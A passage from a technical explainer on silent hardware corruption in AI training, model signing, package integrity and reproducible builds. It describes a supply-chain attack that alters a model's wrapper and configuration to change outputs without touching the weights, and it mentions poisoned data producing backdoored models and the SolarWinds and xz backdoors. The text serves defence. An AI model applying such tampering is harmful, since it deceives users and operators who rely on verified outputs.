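The final check on a file works because somebody already has the correct bytes, but a new multiplication has no known correct result to check against. If a chip returns 57 for 7 × 8, the memory stores 57 with valid check bits, and every later read passes the check. Engineers call this kind of undetected hardware error silent data corruption.

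In July 2025, Meta reported that silent data corruption affects about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for bit flips from "soft errors", such as those caused by cosmic rays. Meta attributes the corruption to the increased density of circuits in AI chips. It gives no time period for either figure, so both are best read as the share of devices affected. At one in a thousand, a cluster of 16,000 chips would contain about 16 bad ones.

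A faulty chip may calculate correctly almost all the time. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 50 times on a GPU they knew was faulty, and only one run went visibly wrong. They traced the fault to one matrix multiplication, which sometimes returned a number near zero, sometimes a large number with the wrong sign, and sometimes infinity. The fault appeared only when the inputs were within certain ranges. Voltage, temperature and age also affect whether such faults appear.

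No test can try every input. Two 32-bit numbers have about 18 billion billion combinations, and trying them all would take nearly 600 years at a billion tests per second. Meta therefore uses three detection systems that make different compromises between coverage and speed.

| System | Method | Speed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleetscanner | Runs dedicated tests while a machine is out of use for maintenance | Covers all machines every 45 to 60 days | Chips that go bad between tests |
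| Ripple | Runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work | Covers all machines within days | Faults that need a longer or more varied test |
| Hardware Sentinel | Looks for suspicious patterns in the errors that ordinary programs raise | Needs no test time | Wrong results that raise no error |

If a chip goes bad at a random moment in a 60-day cycle, it stays in use for another 30 days on average before Fleetscanner tests it. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms the test-based methods by 41%, but does not define the measure.

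Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. They report in *SDCs in the Wild* that standard synthetic tests miss more than 60% of such devices. Lei and colleagues, also working with ByteDance, put the detection rate of specialized diagnostic programs at about 70%. Testing new chips is not enough either, because only a quarter of the defects that Zheng and colleagues tracked appeared before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year after it. When they repeated the computation that had exposed each defect, some chips failed every time and others about once in 100 million repetitions.

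An obvious safeguard is an alarm for infinities and for "not a number" (NaN), the value a computer stores when a calculation has no valid result. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-center GPU and found that only 1.01% of the corrupted numbers were infinities or NaNs. About half had become zero, and most of the rest were wrong but ordinary numbers. Such an alarm could still catch more than 1% of defects, because one defect often corrupted thousands of numbers. However, such alarms had missed most of the real incidents that Lei and colleagues found.

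### Checking a matrix product

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and a matrix product has a property that allows a cheap check. Suppose a chip has to multiply these two matrices, written row by row:

- A = [1 2; 3 4]
- B = [5 6; 7 8]

The correct product is AB = [19 22; 43 50], whose columns add up to 62 and 72. The same totals come from adding up the columns of A first, which gives (4, 6), and multiplying that single row by B:

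- 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62
- 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

If the chip returns 45 instead of 43, the first column adds up to 64 instead of 62 and the check fails. A matching check on the rows fails for the second row, also by 2. The error must be where that row and column cross, and subtracting 2 repairs it. This method is called algorithm-based fault tolerance because the check uses the mathematics of the operation instead of a second run. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 4,096³ multiplications, while the column check takes only 4,096², plus some additions.

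The column check misses errors that cancel. If the chip returns 17 instead of 19 and 45 instead of 43, the first column still adds up to 62. The row check would catch this, but someone who knows both checks can choose four errors that cancel in every row and every column.

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a randomized check that works against any pattern of errors. The checker flips a coin for each row to decide whether to include it in the sum, rather than adding up all the rows. If the coins select only the first row, the checker multiplies the first row of A, (1, 2), by B and gets (19, 22). The faulty product's first row is (17, 22), so the check detects the error. It misses the errors if the coins select both rows or neither, so the chance of catching them is one half.

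Each round of coin flips catches a wrong product with probability at least one half. Suppose the checker flips the coin for a wrong entry's row last. The other coins have already fixed the total error that the other rows contribute to that entry's column. Including the last row changes this total by a nonzero amount, so the total cannot be zero both with and without that row, and at least one outcome of the coin exposes the error. Twenty independent rounds reduce the chance of missing the error to less than one in a million. The checker must flip the coins only after the chip has delivered its product, because an attacker who knew them in advance could choose errors that cancel.

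The checks above assume exact arithmetic. On a real chip, the two ways of computing a column total round differently, so even a chip that works correctly gives slightly different totals. The checker therefore has to accept any difference below some tolerance, and it misses errors smaller than that. With a tolerance of 1 in the example above, the check would reject 45 in place of 43 but accept 43.5. More rounds of Freivalds' check would not help much with such errors, because each round needs a tolerance too.

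The usual tolerance grows with the number of products in each sum and with the rounding error of the number format. For sums of 4,096 products, multiplying the two gives about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic and 32 in bfloat16, the 16-bit format common in training. The mathematical guarantee behind the tolerance holds only if this figure is at most 0.01. When Ma, Pei and colleagues tried the check in bfloat16 in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), it raised false alarms on healthy machines.

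### Training on faulty machines

Ma and colleagues also ran the most direct experiment on how silent corruption affects a language model, using real faulty hardware where most studies simulate faults. They obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption, and paired each with a healthy server running the same training. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, and they confirmed that all the healthy servers produced identical results. Any difference within a pair therefore came from the faulty hardware.

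They first compared results inside the model, after each of its main building blocks. Whenever the numbers differed, they replaced the faulty server's values with the healthy server's so that errors could not build up. Three of the 15 servers made no errors in this setting. On the worst server, about 2.9% of the numbers from one type of block were wrong, while others produced less than one wrong number in a billion. The errors came in bursts, and some wrong values were more than a hundred times too large.

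Ma and colleagues next compared gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that specifies how to change the weights to reduce the loss, which measures prediction error in training. At each step, they divided the size of the error in the faulty server's gradient by the size of the correct gradient. The highest ratio on any server at any step was 5.1%, and the median of the servers' highest ratios was 0.8%.

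Finally, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate while training a model with about 8 billion weights from scratch for 2,500 steps. The loss on every faulty server stayed almost identical to the loss on its healthy partner, but their weights drifted apart. One server made no error until step 450, then its weights quickly diverged from the healthy copy. Most servers drifted at similar rates, even though some made far more errors than others. The researchers infer that an error only pushes training onto a different path, and that the training process itself then drives the two paths apart.

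Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-weight model on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as those trained on healthy servers, though the models often gave different answers to individual questions. Ma and colleagues write that this disagreement was no larger than the effect of shuffling the training data differently. But in their own results for a set of science questions, reshuffling changed 14.6% of the answers, while one faulty server changed 21.5%.

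In some runs the loss jumped. Most of these runs recovered, but on one server the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the resulting model got every test question wrong. The same server also produced a model with zero accuracy on another of the six sets. Random guessing would have scored well above zero, so any final test would catch damage this severe. A server that kept corrupting gradients without visibly changing the loss would be much harder to notice.

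With 32-bit arithmetic, algorithm-based checks raised frequent alarms on only one of the faulty servers. Ma and colleagues suggest that the errors may have been smaller than the checks' tolerance, that they may have occurred outside the matrix multiplications, or that the checks may have slowed the chips enough to prevent some faults. Another result in the study supports the last explanation. One server made errors at every step under light monitoring but only rarely under closer monitoring, which kept the chips less busy.

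The experiment provides strong evidence that real faults can stay hidden during training, but it covers only 15 servers, each training a whole model alone. In a large cluster, one bad chip contributes only a small part of each gradient, but its errors reach every copy of the model. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, another study on real faulty hardware, found that the damage depends strongly on how stable training was to begin with.

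### Detecting an error and redoing the step

The early counts of silent corruption came from two models that are now several generations old. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to it, and Google estimated that it affected Gemini training every week or two. More recently, Lei and colleagues' detection system, AEGIS, found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. All these figures exclude corruption that went undetected.

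After an incident, operators usually go back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and lose the work done since then. Altenbernd and colleagues tried to avoid this by catching the error at once and repeating a single step. Their detector flags sudden changes in how far each step moves the weights. They tested it on models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights by flipping bits during matrix multiplications, about once every 100 steps. In the largest model, the faults raised the final loss from 3.26 to 3.34, and repeating the flagged steps brought it back to 3.26. The detector slowed training by about 1%.

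Gradient clipping, a common safety measure, can increase the damage from a corrupted number. To keep training stable, most software scales down any gradient whose overall size exceeds a limit, by multiplying it by the limit divided by the size. If one corrupted number makes the size infinite, the multiplier becomes zero and the whole gradient disappears. In a large cluster, thousands of chips could lose their work on that step.

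*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the errors with the largest immediate effect are often not the most harmful. The study injected faults into different parts of small language models. Most faults during the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, caused a visible jump in the loss that soon faded. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words the model attends to, hardly changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage.

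TrainSDC therefore protects different parts in different ways:

- It computes the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results.
- For the rest of the forward pass, it compares how much the signal grows on each GPU with the growth on the others. If one stands out, it repeats the step.
- For the backward pass, which computes the gradients, it multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ beforehand and divides the gradients by the same amount afterwards.

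The multiplication works because of how computers store very small numbers. The bits that set a number's scale tend to be 0 in a small gradient, and flipping one from 0 to 1 can make the number thousands of times larger and ruin the whole update. After the multiplication, more of these bits are 1, so a flip tends to shrink the number instead. This does little harm because the update loses only one small contribution.

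TrainSDC increased training time by 1.65% for a Llama model with 1 billion weights and by 6.76% for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. In tests that corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, unprotected training broke down completely, while protected training ended with a loss within 0.001 of a fault-free run. The forward checks caught only 71% of the forward faults in the Llama model and 63% in the Qwen model, but the missed faults did little damage. Overheads from different papers are hard to compare. When Xia and colleagues ran their own version of Altenbernd and colleagues' detector, it slowed training by 11 to 12%, rather than the reported 1%.

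Both studies used artificial faults and switched them off while repeating the step. This generously assumes that faults won't recur, whereas all the faults that Lei and colleagues found at ByteDance were permanent defects that kept recurring on the same chip. If a chip makes the same error twice, comparing its two results won't reveal the error, so it is safer to repeat a suspicious step on another chip.

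AEGIS has been tested on real faults. It runs lightweight checks during training, queues suspicious computations, and repeats them when a GPU would otherwise be idle, comparing the results bit by bit. Its checksums work with 16-bit numbers because they use the higher precision at which GPUs add up products before storing the result. Training software already does some computations twice to save memory, and AEGIS compares the two results. It slowed training by 0.86% on about 10,000 GPUs. After it was deployed, other methods found only one further incident, but that count excludes any corruption that every method missed.

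### Telling a bad chip from a bad answer

Even when people notice that something is wrong, they rarely suspect the hardware first. Zheng and colleagues describe ten training runs at ByteDance that started from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in only six of them, at different steps. A software bug would usually make the loss jump at the same step in every run. The cause was a defective GPU. In other cases, engineers spent days or weeks looking for bugs in correct code.

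To find the bad chip faster, Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter, which gives two halves of a cluster the same data and compares hashes of their intermediate results. The comparison works only if healthy chips produce identical bits, so they first removed the ordinary differences in rounding between runs. Removing them had no measurable effect on training speed, and the hashing adds about 3% overhead while it runs. ByteDance has used the system to resolve 40 incidents.

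Hardware errors are even harder to detect when a model is in use, because there is no loss curve to watch. Meta reports that large deviations in a model's output are fairly easy to detect, but small ones take extensive debugging. If the clinic's agent writes 50 milligrams instead of 5, the cause could be a faulty chip, a habit learned in training or a wrong database entry, and the letter would look the same in each case. Asking the agent again on the same machine does little to identify the cause, because a defective chip may give the right answer the next time.

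The clinic can tell these causes apart only if it kept the exact input and output. It can then rerun the input on another machine, with the same software and a fixed order of arithmetic. If the second machine produces the same wrong dose, the first machine's chip almost certainly did not cause the error, and replacing the chip would not fix it.

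## Signing models, data and code

The hash check in the previous section works because the clinic already has a trusted hash to compare with, but it has none when it downloads a model for the first time. With digital signatures, the clinic needs to get one public key by a safe route, and can then use it to check every later release.

### One release from publisher to clinic

A model release is a folder of files. Besides the weights, it contains a tokenizer, which cuts text into word fragments, and a configuration file with settings. It usually also contains a chat template, which arranges the operator's instructions and the user's message into the text that the model reads. A signed release reaches the clinic in five steps:

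1. The developer's program hashes every file and writes a manifest, a list of file names with their hashes.
2. The program signs the manifest with the developer's private key.
3. The developer uploads the folder to a model hub, a website that hosts models, with the signature in a separate file.
4. The clinic's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files it received and compares the hashes with the manifest.
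5. The program checks whether the signer is one whose signature the clinic accepts for this model.

If someone alters a file, its hash no longer matches the manifest. If they alter the manifest to fit, the signature no longer matches.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for steps 1 and 2. The format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, and uses a single signature to cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. Publishers can sign with a plain key pair, a company certificate or the Sigstore service described below.

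The fifth step needs a written policy, because anyone can make a valid signature with their own key. The documentation for the standard's software, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), explains that hashing and signing have default settings but verification has none, because no default would be sensible. A clinic that uses one of IBM's Granite models could adopt these rules:

- The signer must be granite.preview@ibm.com, the identity that IBM uses for these models, and a named login provider must have confirmed it.
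- The manifest must belong to the model and version that the clinic meant to install. Otherwise someone could substitute a different model that IBM also signed.
- The server must refuse to load the model if any check fails.

Fine-tuning and quantization produce new files, which the developer's signature doesn't cover. The clinic has to sign these files itself and add its own key to the server's policy.

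### Stolen keys and old versions

Someone who steals the developer's private key can sign a doctored model, and it will pass all five steps. The developer can revoke the key by announcing that its signatures no longer count, but an attacker who controls the clinic's connection can hold back the announcement. An expiry date limits the delay, because the key then stops counting unless the developer renews it. A short validity period gives a thief less time, but it also locks out honest users whenever the developer renews late.

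Some attacks don't require the signing key. In a rollback attack, for example, an attacker who controls the download site offers an old version of a model as the latest release. The old version's signature is still valid, even if a newer version has fixed a dangerous flaw in it.

The Update Framework (TUF), which grew out of a 2010 paper by Justin Samuel, Justin Cappos and colleagues, is designed on the assumption that attackers will steal some of the signing keys. It limits what they can do with those keys by dividing signing among four roles.

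| Role | What it signs | Usual place for the keys | What a thief can do with this role's keys alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for every role, and how many of them must sign | Offline, held by several people | Replace the keys of all other roles and take over completely |
| Targets | The names and hashes of the released files | Offline, or with the people who approve releases | Nothing, because users also need a matching snapshot and timestamp |
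| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current targets lists | Online | Nothing, because users also need a matching timestamp |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot, with an expiry date a day or so ahead | Online | Hide new releases until the old snapshot expires |

The clinic's update program starts with the timestamp file. It rejects an expired file, or one with a lower version number than the last one it accepted. It then fetches the snapshot that the timestamp file names, the targets list that the snapshot names, and finally the model, checking signatures, versions and hashes along the way. Comparing version numbers prevents rollback, but a newly installed program has no earlier version to compare against, so it has to rely on the expiry dates.

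Each role can also require a threshold, such as signatures from two of its three keys. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least two is about 0.03%. The same formula applies to von Neumann's majority vote, and in both cases it fails when the failures aren't independent. For example, if all three keys are on one server, a thief who breaks into it gets all of them.

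The OMS manifest lists the files in one release but doesn't identify the latest release, although Maruseac and colleagues mention plans to add details such as the model version. Until then, if the clinic uses OMS alone, it has to record which version it runs, refuse older ones and watch for revocations itself.

### Signing with a login

Long-lived keys are a burden for small publishers, who may lose them or leave them in a shared folder. Sigstore, a free public service, replaces the stored key with a login. To sign a model, the publisher starts the signing program, which goes through these steps:

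1. It creates a new key pair for this one signature.
2. It opens a login page at Google, GitHub or Microsoft. After the publisher logs in, the provider issues a short-lived token that confirms the publisher's identity, such as an email address.
3. It sends the token and the new public key to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the identity. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
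4. It signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. It records the signature and certificate in a public transparency log, and saves them with proof of the log entry in a file next to the model.

By the time the clinic downloads the model, the certificate has expired. The clinic's program therefore checks that the log entry was made while the certificate was valid. It also checks that the certificate comes from Sigstore, that it names the identity and login provider in the clinic's policy, and that the signature and file hashes match.

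There is no private key left to steal, but anyone who takes over the publisher's login account can sign as the publisher. Doing so leaves an entry in a public log, so Sigstore advises publishers to monitor the log for signatures they did not make. The trusted computing base also includes the login provider and Sigstore's certificate authority, since either could vouch for an impostor.

Google tried the method with Kaggle, its site for sharing datasets and models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle automatically signed each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and then labelled it "signed". This takes no effort from publishers and exposes accounts that pose as a well-known company. However, it protects users less against a break-in at Kaggle. Because Kaggle confirms the uploader's identity, an intruder could obtain valid signatures in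 anyone's name, and could also label any file "signed". Users can download the signature and verify it themselves, which would catch a false label but not a signature the intruder obtained through Kaggle's login system.

### What it costs to hash the weights

Making a signature takes milliseconds, so nearly all the time goes to hashing the files. Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, so hashing a single large file uses only one processor core. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, an older 8.6-gigabyte model, takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At that rate, hashing the clinic's 16 gigabytes would delay every server start by up to 48 seconds.

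Sentry computes a Merkle tree on the GPU instead. Each thread, one of the thousands of small tasks that a GPU runs at once, hashes its own 8,192-byte block of weights. The fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as ordinary hashing on a CPU, with the largest gain for SHA-3. The gain for SHA-256 was smaller, at most about 30-fold on a workstation GPU and 52-fold on a data-center GPU, because many CPUs have special instructions for it. The fastest version hashes the weights in place in GPU memory and needs only 54 megabytes of extra space for GPT2-XL. A simpler version first copies all the weights into one continuous stretch of memory and needs 8.6 gigabytes extra.

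Hashing the weights on the GPU also narrows a security gap. If a program checks them in main memory and then sends them to the GPU, someone with access to the machine could change them in between. By the end-to-end argument, the best place to check them is the GPU's own memory. Sentry hashes only the weights, so the configuration and template need a separate check. Some older model files can also run code during loading, so they need checking before they load.

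The largest model in Sentry's tests was GPT2-XL, which is small by current standards. For larger models, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that a CPU needs several minutes to hash 100 gigabytes, and claims that a GPU can do it in seconds. It also estimates 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which is about a minute per 100 gigabytes, so its estimates do not quite agree. A delay of a minute or more matters to a cloud company that starts new servers whenever demand rises, but hardly matters to a clinic that restarts its server once a week.

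Training programs shuffle their data and often mix records from several providers, so Sentry hashes each record separately and adds up the hashes for each provider. The total does not depend on the order of the records, so after one pass the program can compare it with the total that the provider signed. If the clinic deletes a patient's record, it can subtract that record's hash instead of hashing everything again. However, the program can detect a mismatch only after the model has trained on all the data, and that training then has to be thrown away.

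Totals of this kind also need to be long, and Sentry's are only 64 bytes. An attacker who can freely choose about 30,000 records could use the generalized birthday attack to match a given total in roughly 2⁴⁷ steps, whereas finding a SHA-256 collision takes about 2¹²⁸. The Facebook library that Sentry's method is based on normally uses totals of at least 2 kilobytes.

### Who signs models, and who checks

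NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental. The October 2025 release of the signing software was still labeled "alpha".

There seems to be no public count of how many users verify these signatures. Few probably do, because users have to start the check themselves. NVIDIA's software for running models compares checksums automatically, but checking signatures is a separate procedure that requires two additional tools, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. IBM's users also have to install a program and enter a command that names the expected signer.

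Both companies tell users to install the verification program with pip, the standard tool for downloading Python libraries, so the clinic's check on its model is only as reliable as pip's check on that program.

### Package managers

Package managers such as pip download the libraries a project needs from a repository. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026), of the security company Trail of Bits, tested whether 25 popular package managers would detect that the repository had turned malicious. Ryan ran each one on a small sample project in an isolated environment and routed all the environment's traffic through a program that inserted malicious code into the downloads. The environment accepted this program's security certificate, so the altered downloads appeared to come from the real server. An attack counted as successful if the sample project ran the inserted code.

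Ryan tested each package manager with and without a lockfile, which records the exact version of every library a project uses and often its hash.

| Result with default commands | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Checked every download | 2 | Go, vcpkg |
| Checked downloads if the project had a lockfile | 9 | npm, Cargo, Poetry, uv |
| Checked only with a lockfile and extra steps | 5 | pip, Conda, Gradle |
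| Did not check even with a lockfile, or had none | 9 | Maven, Composer, R |

Support for signatures was worse, and only Go's package manager verified them by default. Six others could do so after extra configuration. Nine, including pip, had missing or incomplete verification code, and another nine had no signatures to verify.

The results show what happens if an intruder controls the repository, which is harder than intercepting someone's connection. Nearly all the package managers encrypt their connections, which stops an ordinary eavesdropper from altering a download. Ryan expects attackers to turn to repositories once developers' accounts become harder to break into.

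A lockfile also fails to protect the clinic if the repository is already malicious when the lockfile is created, because it records the hash of the malicious version and every later check passes. Go addresses this by comparing downloads with a public log of hashes, so that a repository cannot easily give one user a different version from everyone else.

IBM's instructions specify version 1.1.1 of the verification program, but a malicious repository could serve any file under that number. The clinic can guard against this by having pip require a particular hash, provided it gets the hash from somewhere other than the repository.

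### Unsigned files around signed weights

A signature on the weights covers only part of what determines a model's answers. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed the output of fifteen models without modifying their weights. They altered the wrapper, the script that prepares the prompt and edits the reply before the user sees it, and a configuration file that the wrapper reads.

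The wrapper contained a hidden marker. The configuration file contained a message authentication code for that marker, made with the attacker's secret key, and a hash of the wrapper itself. If both matched, the wrapper added a harmless banner to the reply. Neither file on its own showed when the banner would appear, so someone who inspected them separately could easily miss the trick. Arif and colleagues uploaded a demonstration to GitHub and to Hugging Face, the largest model hub, and neither site raised a warning.

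The banner was visible in 90 to 100% of outputs, depending on the model. With a signature on the weights alone, it was visible in 73 to 82%. The wrapper still ran its hidden code every time, so the drop does not show that the signature blocked anything. Arif and colleagues attribute such differences to how the output was displayed and processed. Ordinary quality tests would hardly reveal the change either, since the models' scores moved by less than 2 percentage points on six of seven benchmarks.

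The wrapper edits text after the model has finished, so it would work with any model, and the number of models attacked is weak evidence of how remarkable the attack is. The secret key also has to be on the victim's machine when the wrapper runs, and an attacker who can put it there may have easier options. A simpler wrapper with an undisguised instruction would need no key, though an inspection would be more likely to find the instruction.

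Developers often copy wrappers from example projects and treat them as ordinary text to edit. Signing the whole release, including the wrapper and configuration, lets users detect later changes to any of it. OMS supports this with a verification program that compares the complete list of files, and IBM warns users not to add any to the folder before checking. But a wrapper that the clinic copied from elsewhere was never part of the developer's release, so the clinic has to review it and sign it together with the rest.

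Arif and colleagues also propose comparing the wrapper's hash with a trusted one each time the model runs and recording the result. They acknowledge that this detects nothing if the trusted hash came from a malicious wrapper.

### A stolen publishing channel

In 2026, attackers took over the LiteLLM project's software release channel and used it to publish malicious code. LiteLLM is an open-source library that gives programs a single interface to models from many companies, so it often runs on machines that hold passwords for all those companies' services.

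An attack like this defeats most of the checks in this section. The repository has not altered anything, so the download matches the published hash. Ryan's test covered only tampering after publication, and all the package managers in it, including Go, would accept such a release. A signature helps only if the attacker cannot produce one. Many projects let an automated build system sign and publish their releases, so an intruder in that system can get a malicious release signed like any other.

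A signature threshold makes it harder for an attacker to sign a malicious release. If every release needs signatures from two maintainers who keep their keys on separate devices, controlling the build system is not enough. Monitoring the transparency log can reveal a release that nobody on the team made, but only after the release is public.

Users can partly protect themselves. A lockfile with hashes keeps the clinic on the version it already has until someone chooses to update. If the clinic also waits a week before installing new releases, others may find the malicious code first. Waiting also delays security fixes by a week, so the clinic needs an exception for urgent ones.

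### An honest signature on a harmful model

A developer who trained on poisoned data may unknowingly sign and publish a model with a backdoor. Users who check the signature then confirm that they have the model the developer signed, but that model contains the backdoor. Ordinary software has the same problem when an intruder changes a program before its maker signs it, as happened at SolarWinds, although an expert can at least read an ordinary program.

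Maruseac and colleagues say OpenSSF plans to let publishers add signed details about a model, such as its training data sources and the hardware used. These would help the clinic find out whether its model depends on a dataset that later turns out to be poisoned. But if the developer wrongly believes the data was clean, the signature will be valid even though the statement is false.

### What signing stops

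Signing is still useful even though attackers can get around signatures in many ways, because each of these ways requires them to reach the publisher, the publisher's data or a file that nobody signed. Without signatures, an attacker only needs to control one of the places where the files are stored or pass through, and there are many more of those. Gan and Ghodsi list three: the network, the hub and the user's own storage. A signature check just before use stops an attacker who controls any of these but has no signing key.

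The check also catches tampering by some insiders. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance. If someone can write to the storage but cannot sign, the next check will catch any change they make to a stored model.

Signing data stops an attack that needs very little skill. Many public image datasets are only lists of web addresses for pictures on other people's websites. When one of those domain names expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. If the list includes a hash of each picture and the publisher signs the list, the replacements fail the hash check.

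Signatures are also useful after an attack. Once someone discovers that a release is malicious, users can compare hashes to find out whether they have it, and the signature shows which key or account the publisher has to revoke. Without a manifest, the clinic would have to work out from file names and dates which of several similar models it had used on its patients' letters.

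## Checking changes and rebuilding from source

A signature covers whatever the publisher signed, so it doesn't protect users from harmful code added before signing. To guard against such code, software projects have someone other than the author review every change, and they record how they built each release so that others can repeat the build.

### From a changed line to a release

Suppose a programmer at the clinic edits the short program that checks doses before a letter goes out. The clinic keeps the code in Git, the most widely used version-control program, which saves each change as a commit. A commit contains the root hash of a tree of the project's files, the hash of the previous commit, the author's name and a message. Git computes the commit's hash from all of these. If someone altered the third of a thousand commits, its hash would change, and so would the hashes of the 997 commits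 after it. Two people can therefore compare their latest hashes to check whether they have the same files and history.

Git has traditionally used SHA-1, an older hash function. Researchers produced a SHA-1 collision in 2017, and Git now checks for that kind of attack. The author's name in a commit is free text, so a project has to require signed commits to verify who made a change.

Git can also display the difference between two versions:

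```
- max_daily_mg = 50
+ max_daily_mg = 500
```

A pharmacist who has never written a program could ask about the extra zero. The clinic's server can block the change until a second person approves it. It should also cancel the approval if the author edits the code afterwards, since otherwise the author could get a harmless version approved and then replace it. Automatic tests add another check, because the new line would fail a test that requires the program to stop a letter prescribing 60 milligrams.

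A build then turns the source code into the files that users install. If the programmer builds the release on a laptop, anything on the laptop can end up in the result. An isolated build runs on a temporary machine that starts from a known state, uses only inputs whose hashes the project has listed, and is deleted afterwards.

The build service can sign a provenance record that gives the hash of the output, the commit it came from and the build instructions. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF specification, grades these records.

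| Build level | What it requires | How someone could still fake the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project provides a provenance record | Write a false one, since nobody has to sign it |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Attack the service from inside a build, for example by stealing its signing key |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its key away from them | Break into the service itself |

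A build at level 3 can still start from harmful source code. SLSA has a newer set of levels for source code, and the highest requires a second person to approve each change.

in-toto, a framework that began at New York University, checks the whole sequence of steps. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record with the hashes of the files that went in and the files that came out. The user's program checks that the output of each step matches the input of the next, so it notices if someone swaps a file between review and build.

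### SolarWinds and xz

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. In early 2020, intruders whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service installed malware on SolarWinds' build server. When a build of Orion started, the malware replaced one source file with a version that opened a hidden way into the customer's network, then restored the original after the build. SolarWinds signed the compromised software, and up to 18,000 customers downloaded it before the security company FireEye discovered the attack in December.

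The attack made the build differ from the source code in the repository. The repository contained only clean code, so reviewers had nothing to find. A provenance record from the same server would probably have listed the clean commit. But building the same code on an uninfected machine would have produced a different file. SolarWinds later began building each release in several separate environments and comparing the results.

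Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes to xz, a compression library that many Linux systems use, for more than two years and became a maintainer. Meanwhile, other accounts pressed the overworked original maintainer to accept help. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that let anyone holding a particular key run commands on affected servers through the remote-login program. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached mostly test versions of the large Linux distributions.

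An isolated build with perfect provenance would not have stopped this attack, because the source code was harmful. Review failed because the attacker, Jia Tan, was one of the people who approved changes. Jia Tan had also hidden the harmful code in compressed files that looked like test data, so reviewers could not read changes to them. The script that unpacked the code during the build was in the release archive but not in the repository, so comparing the two would have exposed it.

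Yan Li and colleagues automated this comparison for Python packages and tried it on 2,984 popular ones, according to the July report from Reproducible Builds (2026). Version labels seemed to work for 85% of them, but auditing the rest would have meant going through more than 10.3 million commits. Matching file contents instead reduced the total to under 65,000.

### Building the same program twice

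A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy. Many builds fail this test for harmless reasons. According to *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026), the most common are timestamps and the names of the folders where the build ran. A program that stores its build time differs with every build, so developers make the build use the date of the last source change instead.

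Debian, a Linux distribution with tens of thousands of packages, has worked on reproducible builds for more than ten years. In May 2026, volunteers rebuilt the packages that Debian distributes for its next release and compared the results with the originals byte for byte. Levsen reports that 97.2% of packages for ordinary PC processors matched, as did 98.3% of packages that work on any processor. The Reproducible Builds project also runs a harder test that deliberately varies the build conditions. In June, 95.4% of packages for PC processors passed it.

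Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian's software now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible, though there will be exceptions.

Users benefit only if someone rebuilds the software and their own computers check the results. In June 2026, Reproducible Builds described a demonstration in which a Debian system queries two independent rebuilders about each package and installs it only if enough of them have signed a statement that they got the same bytes. This vote among builders avoids the trouble that language models cause in such votes, because honest builders produce identical output.

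The Python packages that most AI software depends on are much further behind. Jens Dietrich, Spencer Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases with two automatic rebuilding tools. According to Reproducible Builds, only 15.4% of the first tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the second's matched the published package byte for byte. The researchers then wrote a program that ignores differences it can show to be harmless. Among the rebuilds that started from equivalent source code, it accepted 60.2% for the first tool and 78.9% for the second. Anyone who relies on these results has to trust the program's rules about what is harmless.

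Rebuilding also gets harder with time. Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible, and 17% of the builds failed, mostly because something they depended on was no longer available. Of the builds that succeeded, 94% were still identical. To be able to rebuild its software in five years, the clinic should keep copies of the libraries and build tools as well as the source code.

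A successful rebuild shows that the program matches its source code and tools, but not that they are safe. For example, anyone who rebuilt xz from the compromised release archive would have reproduced the backdoor.

### A backdoor in the compiler

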